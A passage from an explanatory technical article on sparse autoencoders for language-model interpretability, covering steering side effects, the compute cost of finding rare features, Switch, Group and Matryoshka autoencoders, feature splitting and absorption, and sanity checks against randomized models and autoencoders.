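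McGrath and colleagues steered the model to talk like a pirate while it described the Andromeda Galaxy. At a strength of 0.4, a few pirate expressions appeared, and at about 0.5 the whole style changed. At 0.6, most of the facts were still correct. At 1.0, many were wrong, and the model gave some of the galaxy's measurements in nautical units. By 1.4, every factual claim was false, but the language model that judged the answers gave a high score because its instructions covered only coherence and pirate style. Changing one latent can damage abilities that seem unrelated to it, and an automated evaluation can miss the damage.

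They also found that no single dictionary suits every purpose. Narrower, sparser dictionaries near the middle of the model worked better for steering, while wider ones in early or late layers would probably be better for classifying text.

McGrath and colleagues published no reconstruction error, downstream loss or interpretability score for the 70B model. They say only that the autoencoder captures a fraction of the model's computation, and they cite Engels and colleagues' work as early evidence that greater scale alone won't fix this. For its earlier 8B autoencoder, Goodfire described a measure that compares the reconstruction with zeros, so even a good score would have the same weakness as the 98.2% reported for GPT-4. The release shows that a small company can produce a usable dictionary for a 70B model, but not how complete that dictionary is.

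Other researchers could measure the dictionary's quality. Goodfire had retired its own demonstration and programming interface by February 2026, but Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, also supports the dictionary. Neuronpedia described Llama 3.3 70B as the site's biggest model yet.

Goodfire has also released autoencoders for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which may have less superposition than an ordinary one, so comparing it with Llama 3.3 70B would mix the effects of size and architecture.

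### What Anthropic and OpenAI kept private

Templeton and colleagues withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off some of their plots for safety and competitive reasons. Without knowing the length of the model's activation vectors, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how many latents the dictionaries had per dimension. The paper also gives no separate reconstruction figures for the three dictionaries.

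OpenAI released its code, a set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small and a website for browsing latents from both GPT-2 small and GPT-4. It didn't release the GPT-4 autoencoder, which outsiders couldn't run without GPT-4's activations anyway. Outsiders can read the passages that activate a GPT-4 latent, but they can't test it on new text, switch it off or measure what the reconstruction leaves out. Only the companies can therefore repeat the experiments behind the strongest claims about production models.

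## What would it cost to find nearly all the features?

With current methods, finding nearly all the features in a large model would probably take many times more compute than training the model did. Nobody knows how many features there are. Most of the compute would go toward finding rare features, because they require both a wider autoencoder and more training data.

### Why rare features set the cost

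Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for their widest GPT-4 autoencoder. In that much text, a feature present on one token in a billion appears about 40 times, while a feature present on one token in a thousand appears 40 million times, so more text is needed only for the rarer feature.

Rare features are also among the last to get a latent. In the coverage test on Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary with N live latents usually missed concepts that appeared less often than about once in N tokens. Templeton and colleagues add that if an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of a feature to learn it, training data must also grow in proportion to N. Reaching features half as common would then take twice as many latents and twice as many tokens, or four times the compute.

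The usual treatment of dead latents may make this worse. A latent that perfectly detected a once-in-a-billion feature would nearly always count as dead, and Gao and colleagues' method of reviving dead latents could pull it away from the feature it had learned.

### How many features might there be?

Chris Olah's July 2024 Anthropic note "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?" suggests that Claude has at least a hundred times as many features as the 13 million or so that Anthropic had found, which would be over a billion. The widest Claude dictionary had latents for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections there, and Olah reckoned that each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places. There might also be very many features for memorized text, each extremely rare. Without major breakthroughs, he wrote, "it may be effectively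 impossible for us to resolve features rarer than some level."

Olah meant this as speculation. The note's title is a question, and it appeared in another of Anthropic's informal collections of preliminary results. He also left open whether a method could be orders of magnitude more efficient. The estimate assumes that Claude has a separate feature for every place it represents. If Claude represents a coffee shop by combining features for its street, name and type of business, the true number of features could be much smaller.

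OpenAI gave a higher range, saying that to fully map the concepts in frontier models "we may need to scale to billions or trillions of features". This estimate appears in a list of limitations, without a supporting calculation. Because the range spans a factor of a thousand, we can infer little from it except that OpenAI considered 16 million latents far too few.

Templeton and colleagues thought it "quite likely" that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude's middle layer. They said they had no estimate of the total number of features and no way to tell when they had found them all. They believed that finding every feature in every layer would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". Anthropic was firmer when it announced the work to a general audience, saying that with its current approach the computation "would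 vastly exceed the compute used to train the model in the first place".

### A rough estimate

None of these statements comes with a worked cost, but we can estimate one. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, use the standard approximation that training takes six operations per parameter per token. An autoencoder with n latents on activations of length d has about 2nd parameters, so training it on T tokens takes

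compute ≈ 12 · n · d · T

If the number of training tokens T grows with the number of latents n as n^0.65, as it did for GPT-4, training 100 times as many latents takes about 20 times as many tokens and about 2,000 times as much compute.

GPT-4's activation length is secret, so this estimate uses GPT-3's, which is 12,288. With 16.8 million latents, the autoencoder has 412 billion parameters, more than twice as many as GPT-3. Training it on 40 billion tokens takes about 10²³ operations, roughly a third of GPT-3's training compute. The table extends this estimate to wider autoencoders under two assumptions about the data they need, with compute in multiples of GPT-3's training compute.

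| Latents | Tokens, growing as n^0.65 | Compute | Tokens, growing as n | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million | 40 billion | 0.3 | 40 billion | 0.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 800 billion | 630 | 4 trillion | 3,200 |
| 170 billion | 16 trillion | 1.3 million | 400 trillion | 32 million |

These figures are for a single layer, and GPT-3 has 96. They may be too low, because Gao and colleagues stopped their widest run before it converged. They may also be too high, because Gao and colleagues' code skips inactive latents in every step except the encoder's forward pass. By the formula above, this could reduce the compute by up to a factor of six.

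The ratio is also worse for GPT-3 than it would be for a newer model, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on little text for its size. Llama 3.3 70B has activations of length 8,192, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Training an autoencoder with 1.7 billion latents on one layer of that model would take about 20 times the model's training compute if the number of tokens used to train the autoencoder grows as n^0.65, and about 100 times if it grows in proportion to n. Even with the full sixfold saving, training the autoencoder would take more compute than training the model. If there are over a billion features per layer, Anthropic's claim looks right.

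### Why the exponent must break

Gao and colleagues warn that the exponent of 0.65 can't hold forever. If the number of tokens keeps growing more slowly than the number of latents, the number of tokens each latent can learn from approaches zero. With 32 active latents per token, the average latent would be active on about 76,000 training tokens in the first row of the table and, under the n^0.65 assumption, about 15,000 in the second and 3,000 in the third.

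Gao and colleagues don't say where the trend would break. The averages suggest that it could continue for a while, but common latents account for much of the activity, so the rarest ones would run short of examples much sooner. A feature that appears once in a billion tokens hardly affects the average reconstruction error, so an autoencoder could seem fully trained long before it had learned its rarest features.

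It is therefore safer to assume that tokens grow in proportion to latents when estimating the compute needed to find nearly all the features. Under that assumption, 100 times as many latents require 10,000 times as much compute. Data would also become a problem, because training would require 400 trillion tokens, more than 25 times as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.3.

### Splitting the autoencoder into experts

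Templeton and colleagues suggested using a mixture of experts to reduce the compute that autoencoders need, and Mudide and colleagues built one, called a Switch SAE. It consists of a router and many small TopK autoencoders, which are the experts. For each activation, the router gives every expert a probability, and only the most probable expert reconstructs the activation. With 64 experts of equal size, each token uses about a sixty-fourth of the latents. Multiplying the reconstruction by the chosen expert's probability lets training adjust the router, and an extra loss term penalizes uneven use of the experts.

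On GPT-2 small, Switch SAEs often reached the same error as ordinary TopK autoencoders with about a tenth of the compute, but they needed more latents. A feature that occurs in many kinds of text may need a separate latent in several experts, and 5–10% of the directions in the Switch dictionaries had a near-duplicate, compared with almost none in the TopK dictionaries. At equal width, the Switch SAEs had higher error, but the gap shrank as the autoencoders got wider, which is encouraging for large runs. In automated tests, the Switch latents were about as interpretable as the TopK latents.

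The method also worked on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, where a version with eight experts explained 95.5% of the variance, compared with 96.1% for a TopK autoencoder of the same width. It did worse on the outputs of attention and MLP layers in GPT-2 small. Mudide and colleagues didn't test it on a model anywhere near the size of GPT-4.

If compute grows as n^1.65, where n is the number of latents, a tenfold saving allows only about four times as many latents for the same compute. The method also doesn't address the shortage of examples. If a feature appears 40 times and the router divides those tokens about evenly among four experts, each expert trains on only about ten examples of it.

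### Sharing one autoencoder between layers

Each layer changes the residual stream only slightly, so neighboring layers have similar activations. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) used this similarity to train fewer autoencoders. They measured the angles between activations at different layers, grouped the most similar layers, and trained one autoencoder per group on activations from randomly chosen layers in that group.

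| Subject model | Layers | Groups | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6 | 42.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 9 | 53.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 6 | 53.7% |

The savings include the compute used to generate activations. The method increased the share of unexplained variance by about 0.015. Ghilardi and colleagues also compared it with training a smaller autoencoder for every layer using the same total compute. On Pythia-1B, the shared autoencoders increased the model's loss by 6.4%, compared with 8.1% for the smaller ones.

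Sharing autoencoders between layers could save more in deeper models if more of their layers are alike, but Ghilardi and colleagues tested no model larger than 1 billion parameters. Sharing also doesn't reduce the cost of covering a single layer. Autoencoders can sometimes be shared between models too. Ghilardi and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained on a base Gemma model also work on the version tuned to follow instructions, so a developer might not have to train new ones after fine-tuning.

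### Reusing stored activations

Koriagin and colleagues studied how many different activations an autoencoder needs if it sees each of them several times. They kept the total amount of training fixed and looked for the smallest set of stored activations that came within 0.005 of the best run's explained variance. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1 8B with 1.28 billion training tokens. Because they tested only certain set sizes, each result is a range.

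| Latents | Best explained variance | Different activations needed | Reduction in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.653 | 20–40 million | 32–64 times |
| 32,000 | 0.681 | 40–80 million | 16–32 times |
| 64,000 | 0.703 | 80–160 million | 8–16 times |
| 128,000 | 0.720 | 160–320 million | 4–8 times |

The number of activations needed grows in proportion to the number of latents, with at least about 1,200 needed per latent. If this trend continued, 1.7 billion latents would need at least 2 trillion different activations, well above the 800 billion tokens that the n^0.65 trend predicts. The comparison is rough because the two trends come from different models, but it is another reason to doubt that the 0.65 exponent holds at 1.7 billion latents.

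Replaying activations mainly saves storage. The autoencoder still trains for the same number of steps, so the only compute saved is what the subject model would have used to generate fresh activations. For a dictionary of 16,000 latents on Llama-3.1 8B, generating activations takes about ten times as much compute as training on them, so the saving could be large. In the GPT-3 example with 16.8 million latents, the saving is only about a tenth of the total compute. Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure running time.

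Replay also works worst for rare features, because an autoencoder can't learn a feature missing from the stored set. If tokens were independent, a set of 160 million activations would have an 85% chance of containing no example of a once-in-a-billion feature. With 1.28 billion fresh activations, the chance would be 28%. Missing such a feature would barely change explained variance, so the sets in the table are large enough for good reconstruction but perhaps too small to cover rare features.

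None of these methods comes close to offsetting the 2,000-fold or 10,000-fold increase in cost. A Switch SAE shared between layers might cut the cost by a factor of 20 in total if the savings multiply, but none of these studies tested the combination. Templeton and colleagues also called for methods that learn rare features from fewer examples, and suggested using gradients from the subject model. Such methods would directly address the shortage of examples, but at the time Templeton and colleagues could only hope for them.

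### The cost of labelling

A complete dictionary would still need descriptions of its latents. Ghilardi and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that automated labelling can cost thousands of dollars, so they labelled only 64 latents per autoencoder in their tests.

For each latent, their explainer model read 20 passages of 32 tokens, or 640 tokens in total, and half of the passages activated the latent. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, reading these passages would cost about $11,000 for 16.8 million latents, $1.1 million for 1.7 billion and $640 million for a trillion. Writing and testing the explanations would add to the cost. The total grows only in proportion to the number of latents, so labelling would become a smaller share of the budget as dictionaries got wider.

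Finding suitable passages for rare latents is harder. Ghilardi and colleagues searched a sample of 10 million tokens, which would probably contain no examples of a feature that fires once in a billion tokens. Collecting ten examples would require searching about 10 billion tokens.

Researchers may not need to label every latent in advance. Templeton and colleagues usually found the latents relevant to a particular question by running one or a few well-chosen prompts and looking at which latents were active. Researchers using this method would need descriptions of only those latents.

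### Is full coverage necessary?

The same argument might apply to training. A researcher who wants to know how a model handles chemistry doesn't need latents for San Francisco's coffee shops. Suppose a concept appears once in a billion tokens of general text but once in a million tokens of chemistry papers. By the coverage rule, an autoencoder trained on chemistry papers might need about a million live latents, instead of a billion, to find it. This would work only if coverage depends on the concept's frequency in the autoencoder's training data. Templeton and colleagues couldn't rule out that its frequency in the subject model's training data matters instead.

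A sparse autoencoder can also capture a specific concept without a dedicated latent, since several broader latents can together identify it. Rare features affect few predictions, which is why Olah considered them less important individually.

However, choosing the data in advance gives up part of the appeal of sparse autoencoders, their ability to find things nobody thought to look for, such as Claude's latent for internal conflict. If researchers already know which concept they want, they can collect examples of it and train a simple classifier. Templeton and colleagues argue that a dictionary is still more convenient, because one training run provides millions of directions, while each classifier may need its own dataset. The directions they built from the same few examples they had used to find latents were hard to interpret and mostly failed to steer the model, though they caution that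 this may not hold with more examples.

Safety is the strongest reason to seek full coverage. Templeton and colleagues hoped that researchers might one day give high assurance that a model won't help with biological weapons by checking or suppressing the relevant latents. A dictionary with gaps can't provide that assurance, because the model might use a feature that has no latent. Even a feature that is rare in the training data can still matter, because a harmful behavior triggered once in a billion tokens will occur about 1,000 times in a trillion tokens of use.

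The coverage needed therefore depends on the claim. Researchers can use an incomplete dictionary to show that a model represents a concept, or to find leads for further experiments. To show that a model has no feature of a certain kind, they would need nearly complete coverage of the relevant area and a way to confirm it. Even perfect coverage of features might not be enough, because the floor in the reconstruction error suggests that activations also contain structure that extra latents don't capture.

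## Do the features belong to the model or to the method?

The features belong partly to the method. The latents that an autoencoder learns depend on its width, its sparsity level and probably its random starting point. Several popular scores also stay almost as high when researchers randomize the subject model or part of the autoencoder. A high average score on a large model is therefore weak evidence that the latents match the model's own features, although sparse autoencoders may still find real features.

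### Feature splitting

As an autoencoder gets wider, several more specific latents often replace a general one. Researchers call this feature splitting. In Bricken and colleagues' small model, for example, a latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) split into latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied splitting in Gemma Scope's autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, using a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. In one autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, they found two latents for words that start with L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. To count such splits, they trained a classifier on the most useful latent for each letter, then on the best two, the best three and so on. They counted a split if adding a latent raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03.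 (F1 combines precision, the share of positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that the classifier finds. A perfect score is 1.) Sparser autoencoders had more splits.

Splitting isn't necessarily harmful, since both L latents are easy to understand, but it means the number of latents isn't a count of the model's features. Splitting can also raise explanation scores, since specific latents are easier to describe. It is by definition an effect of the autoencoder's width, and Chanin and colleagues didn't test whether it also depends on the size of the subject model.

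### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues also found a more troubling pattern, which they call feature absorption. A latent seems to respond to a general property, but it doesn't activate on some examples of that property because a more specific latent activates instead.

For example, suppose a model stores "starts with S" along (1, 0) and "short" along (0, 1). The word "short" has both features, so its activation is (1, 1), while other words that start with S give (1, 0). An autoencoder with one latent for each feature needs both latents to represent "short", each with a value of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2 (with λ = 1). The autoencoder could instead point the "short" latent along (0.71, 0.71) and switch off the "starts with S" latent on that word. The "short" latent then reconstructs (1, 1) alone with a value of 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41. The encoder can switch off the "starts with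 S" latent by using (1, −1) as its encoder direction, which gives 1 on other S words and 0 on "short".

Training therefore favors the version with the exception, even though the latent's description doesn't reveal that exception. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in a case like this one. They also trained an autoencoder on four artificial features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only with another.

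The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", even though the model could name that word's first letter. A latent for variants of "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction a linear classifier had learned, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But it was about five times as active as the main latent is when it fires, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

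Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other latent did. Once the "starts with S" component had been removed from the latent's direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the "short" latent carried the information about the first letter.

To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the linear classifier got right but that activated none of the main latents for that letter. They counted a word as a case of absorption if another latent had a cosine above 0.025 with the classifier's direction and affected the answer much more than any other latent did. The rate was higher in wider autoencoders and in sparser ones. They consider this rate an underestimate because their test misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature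 or where the main latent is weakly active.

Most explanation scores don't detect absorption well, because they rarely test whether a latent is active every time its concept is present. A latent for deception could fail to activate on some kinds of deception if those kinds had their own latents. Widening the dictionary, the usual remedy for missing features, makes absorption worse.

Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, but they didn't test whether it increases with model size. It might, because a larger model presumably represents more specific concepts that could absorb general ones.

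### Are the latents canonical units?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no width gives the right dictionary, which would make splitting and absorption matter more. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units don't break down into smaller ones).

To test completeness, they moved latents from wider autoencoders into narrower ones, a method they call stitching. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, it carries information the narrower autoencoder lacked. If the error rises, the narrower autoencoder already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used the cosine similarity between latents to predict the effect. On GPT-2 small, they classed a latent as novel if its cosine similarity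 with every latent in the narrower autoencoder was below 0.7.

By this rule, 657 of the latents in a dictionary of 1,536 had no counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of them responds to "make sure". The smaller autoencoder's squared error was 0.59 higher when this latent was active than when it was inactive, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger autoencoder, so the smaller one was missing something specific.

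Leask and colleagues then moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288. At each step, they added the wider dictionary's novel latents and replaced the old ones with their counterparts. Both changes lowered the error on average, so a wider dictionary contains new information as well as finer versions of existing latents, as Claude's dictionaries did.

Some latents in the wider dictionaries closely resembled several latents in the narrower ones, which suggested that they combined those narrower dictionaries' latents. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each color and shape, needs two active latents to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for every combination, so it needs only one active latent. This is sparser, but the dictionary no longer has separate latents for colors and shapes.

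To check whether latents in a real dictionary combine simpler features, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 small dictionary. This "meta-autoencoder" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts such as scientists, famous people and words starting with E, and a latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

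These parts accounted for 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents, which would usually concern other topics. The meta-autoencoder's own latents also resembled those of an ordinary autoencoder of similar width, which supports the idea that wide dictionaries partly recombine what narrow ones contain.

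The evidence that dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that their latents aren't atomic. Stitching directly shows that narrow dictionaries miss information. But a model might represent Einstein as a separate concept and store him near other scientists only because they have much in common. The parts leave 45% of the variance unexplained, which is consistent with this.

According to Leask and colleagues, larger dictionaries have more latents that break down into parts, so this problem grows with width. They studied no dictionaries with millions of latents. They also studied only two models, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, so their results can't show whether the problem also grows with the size of the subject model. The share of novel latents isn't comparable between the two models, because they used a cosine threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 small and 0.4 for Gemma.

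### Do two training runs agree?

Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that runs with different random starting points find different latents, so the dictionary is not unique. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, cite this as evidence that autoencoders are highly sensitive to their starting point. They add that dictionary learning in general has no unique solution unless the data meet fairly strong conditions.

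Disagreement between runs doesn't prove that the latents are artefacts. In dictionaries trained on Claude, concepts near a certain frequency had an even chance of having a latent. If luck in training decides which of these concepts get one, two runs will find different sets of real features. Common features should be more stable. For example, Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script reappeared in an autoencoder trained on a different model. Feature splitting probably lowers agreement in wider dictionaries, because a feature can be divided in many ways.

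Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that agreement between runs doesn't prove that latents are meaningful. Two runs could agree because both reflect the same patterns in the text, even if the subject model had learned nothing.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

The main attempt to fix splitting and absorption is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025. It contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each inside the next, and trains each one to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. For example, the dictionaries might be the first 1,000 latents, the first 4,000 and all 16,000, and the loss would be the sum of their three reconstruction errors.

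This discourages absorption because the smallest dictionary can't rely on specific latents outside it. Suppose it contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. If the "starts with S" latent is active, the dictionary reconstructs the activation (1, 1) as (1, 0), for a squared error of 1. If absorption has switched the latent off, the reconstruction is (0, 0), for an error of 2. Absorption, which saved an active latent in an ordinary autoencoder, now increases the smallest dictionary's reconstruction error.

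In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues credit the Matryoshka design with notable progress but find that absorption persists. They trained Matryoshka autoencoders with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B and scored them on a scale where higher numbers mean less absorption.

| Active latents per token | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
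|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1 | 90.8 |
| 40 | 91.6 | 97.4 |
| 80 | 94.7 | 99.0 |
| 160 | 97.4 | 99.2 |

The larger model had less absorption at every sparsity level, but the two models come from different families, so this doesn't show that larger models generally have less absorption. Gemma's dictionary was also narrower relative to the dimension of its activations, so it probably had fewer specific latents that could absorb general ones.

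Narayanaswamy and colleagues then replaced 30% of the input tokens with "..." during training to break up features that usually occur together. With 20 active latents, the scores rose to 88.5 and 94.6, while explained variance fell by about 0.9 percentage points on Pythia and 0.4 on Gemma. With 80 active latents, however, replacing tokens made absorption on Gemma slightly worse.

Nested dictionaries also make reconstruction harder, because the early latents must contribute to several reconstructions at once. Korznikov and colleagues compared four designs on artificial data with correlated features. With 100 active latents, the Matryoshka autoencoder explained 84% of the variance, compared with 89% for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. It also recovered the true features less accurately, with an average cosine of 0.38 between a true feature and its closest latent, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK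 and 0.83 for TopK. Reducing absorption is therefore not enough to recover the right features, and success with 4,096 latents doesn't show that the method works with millions.

### Autoencoders for randomized transformers

A test of what a model has learned should give a much lower score to a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These models suit the question well because they form one family trained on the same data.

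For each model size, they trained TopK autoencoders on the normal model and on several randomized versions. One was the model at the start of training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these replaced all the weights, and the other kept the trained token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random embedding each time a token occurred, so the input carried no consistent information.

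Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation for each of 100 random latents from each autoencoder. It then read passages with some tokens marked and judged whether the marks fitted the explanation. The score is the chance that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The control scored near chance, but the randomized models often scored about as well as the trained ones. The randomized versions of the smallest model had relatively low scores, but the gap was narrower for the largest model. This narrowing is the clearest sign in this section of a problem that grows with the size of the subject model. Scores also rose with model size for every version except the control, so a researcher who tested only the trained models might have concluded that larger models have clearer features.

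However, the autoencoders grew with the models, because Heap and colleagues gave each one 64 times as many latents as the activation had dimensions, or about 33,000 for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. They suspect that scores rose because latents in wider autoencoders are more specific and thus easier to classify. When they varied the width over an eightfold range on Pythia-160M, the trained and randomized models still had similar scores, so a particular choice of width doesn't explain the similarity. But their tests don't separate the effects of width and model size on the gap.

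Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the high scores. The first is that text is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any given passage, and a random network preserves this structure. If an input is a sum of a few feature directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of the same number of new directions, which an autoencoder can also find. The second is that random networks produce outputs that are even sparser than their inputs. When they passed word embeddings through a small random network, autoencoders could reconstruct the outputs with fewer or weaker active latents than the inputs. They leave open which explanation matters more in transformers.

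Many latents in the randomized models responded to one or a few specific tokens, so a description such as "the word 'river'" would be correct. An average score gives full credit for such features even though they require no learning. Heap and colleagues therefore also used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, this spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features become more abstract. In randomized models, it was usually lower and didn't show the same increase. The measure is crude, since the control had a high spread without any abstract features, but it showed a difference that the explanation scores didn't.

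Two earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues' explanation scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one, which fits the low scores Heap and colleagues saw for small randomized models. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from untrained ones. Heap and colleagues reply that rare words often match meaningful concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in the data. They don't claim that autoencoders find no more in trained transformers than in random ones.

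### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the subject model. They started with artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Each autoencoder had the correct number of latents and sparsity target. When some features were much more common than others, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders all explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

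This test is demanding because the compressed-sensing formula k · log(n/k), with the constant set to 1, gives a required length of about 102, slightly more than the 100 available. TopK still recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. In the same setting, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features but explained about 67% of the variance, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right dictionary.

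For real models, they compared normal autoencoders with three restricted versions. One had a fixed random decoder, so its latents had random directions. Another had a random encoder, so each latent responded to a random pattern, although training could still adjust its activation threshold. In the third, training could change the decoder's directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table shows the results for BatchTopK autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents per token.

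| | Fully trained | Decoder near its random start | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Classification with the best single latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

In an automated test of explanations, where guessing would score 0.5, the autoencoder whose decoder stayed near its random start scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90. With the random encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

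None of the three baselines comes close to fully trained autoencoders on every test, and the closest baseline differs from test to test. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders is therefore too strong. In 30 comparisons across two models and three layers, full training gave significantly better reconstruction every time. It was significantly better for classification in 21 comparisons and for editing in 20.

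The baseline with the best results is also less random than it sounds, because training can turn every latent substantially toward a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has essentially no chance of lying within any latent's permitted range. That rules out close alignment but not partial alignment. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting direction. By comparison, the best of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space would typically reach a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature.

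Even with a stricter limit of 0.95, a latent could reach a cosine of 0.31 with such a feature. Explained variance fell to 0.69 under this limit, but the editing score was still 0.68. This supports the narrower point that the editing test doesn't require accurate directions.

The other two baselines each still train half of the autoencoder. When the decoder is random, the trained encoder can still detect useful properties, so the classification score of 0.69 doesn't measure how well random detectors do. The random encoder is a better control for that test, and its score of 0.64 is still well above the 0.5 expected by chance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by luck. If so, this source of error grows with the autoencoder's width.

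The editing test has a different weakness, which is that in some cases it could hardly distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. The test is to change one fact, such as the country that Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The score averages success at both, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. One failed autoencoder on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and scored 0.485. Fully trained autoencoders scored only about 0.53 on that model and 0.51 on a later layer of Gemma.

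A possible defense of sparse autoencoders is that groups of latents represent features together even if individual latents don't. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by classifying text with the best five latents. Fully trained autoencoders beat the best restricted version by 3% to 8%. Korznikov and colleagues consider this advantage marginal, though it could matter if the simpler features account for most of the score.

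The comparison between Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3-8B is weak evidence about the effect of model size. Restricting the decoder reduced explained variance by 0.07 on the middle layer of Gemma and by 0.11 on Llama, but the difference in single-latent classification was smaller on Llama. The models also come from different families, and Llama's dictionary was wider. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

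### Which measures can compare small and large models?

Randomizing the subject model shows how much of a score comes from the text and the network's architecture, while randomizing the autoencoder shows how much comes from the autoencoder's size and flexibility.

| Measure | Trained and randomized models | Fully trained and partly random autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Often similar | Full training better in 30 of 30 comparisons |
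| Downstream loss | Not meaningful for randomized models | Often close |
| Explanation scores | Often similar, especially for large models | Close if the decoder can change slightly |
| Spread over tokens | Usually greater in trained models | Not tested |
| Classification with one latent | Not tested | Full training better in 21 of 30 |
| Editing facts | Not tested | Full training better in 20 of 30 |

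Reconstruction error holds up best, but it supports only a limited claim. It can show that a dictionary of a given width and sparsity reconstructs a larger model's activations less accurately, as Gao and colleagues found, but not how many of the model's features the dictionary contains. Training the same autoencoders on randomized versions of each model would show how much of the increase in error comes from the larger architecture alone.

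Comparing models of different sizes by their explanation scores requires randomized controls with equally wide dictionaries. Researchers should also report how widely each latent's activations are spread over tokens, because the Pythia results suggest that the gap in explanation scores between trained and randomized models can shrink while the trained model's latents remain less tied to single tokens.

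Absorption rates are promising because the first-letter task has known answers, but researchers would have to adjust the method for each model. The cosine threshold of 0.025 is barely above 0.021, the typical overlap between random directions in Gemma 2 2B. In Pythia-70M, the typical overlap is 0.044, so a random latent could easily pass that part of the test.

Evidence about individual latents can be much stronger than these averages. A randomized transformer could easily produce a latent for a particular word, but it is very unlikely to produce one like Claude's latent for functions that add. That latent depends on what the code does and changes the model's answer in the expected way. Such examples show that some features belong to the model. To estimate how many do, researchers would have to run similar tests on randomly chosen latents and repeat them at several model sizes.

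## Do single neurons become clearer in larger models?

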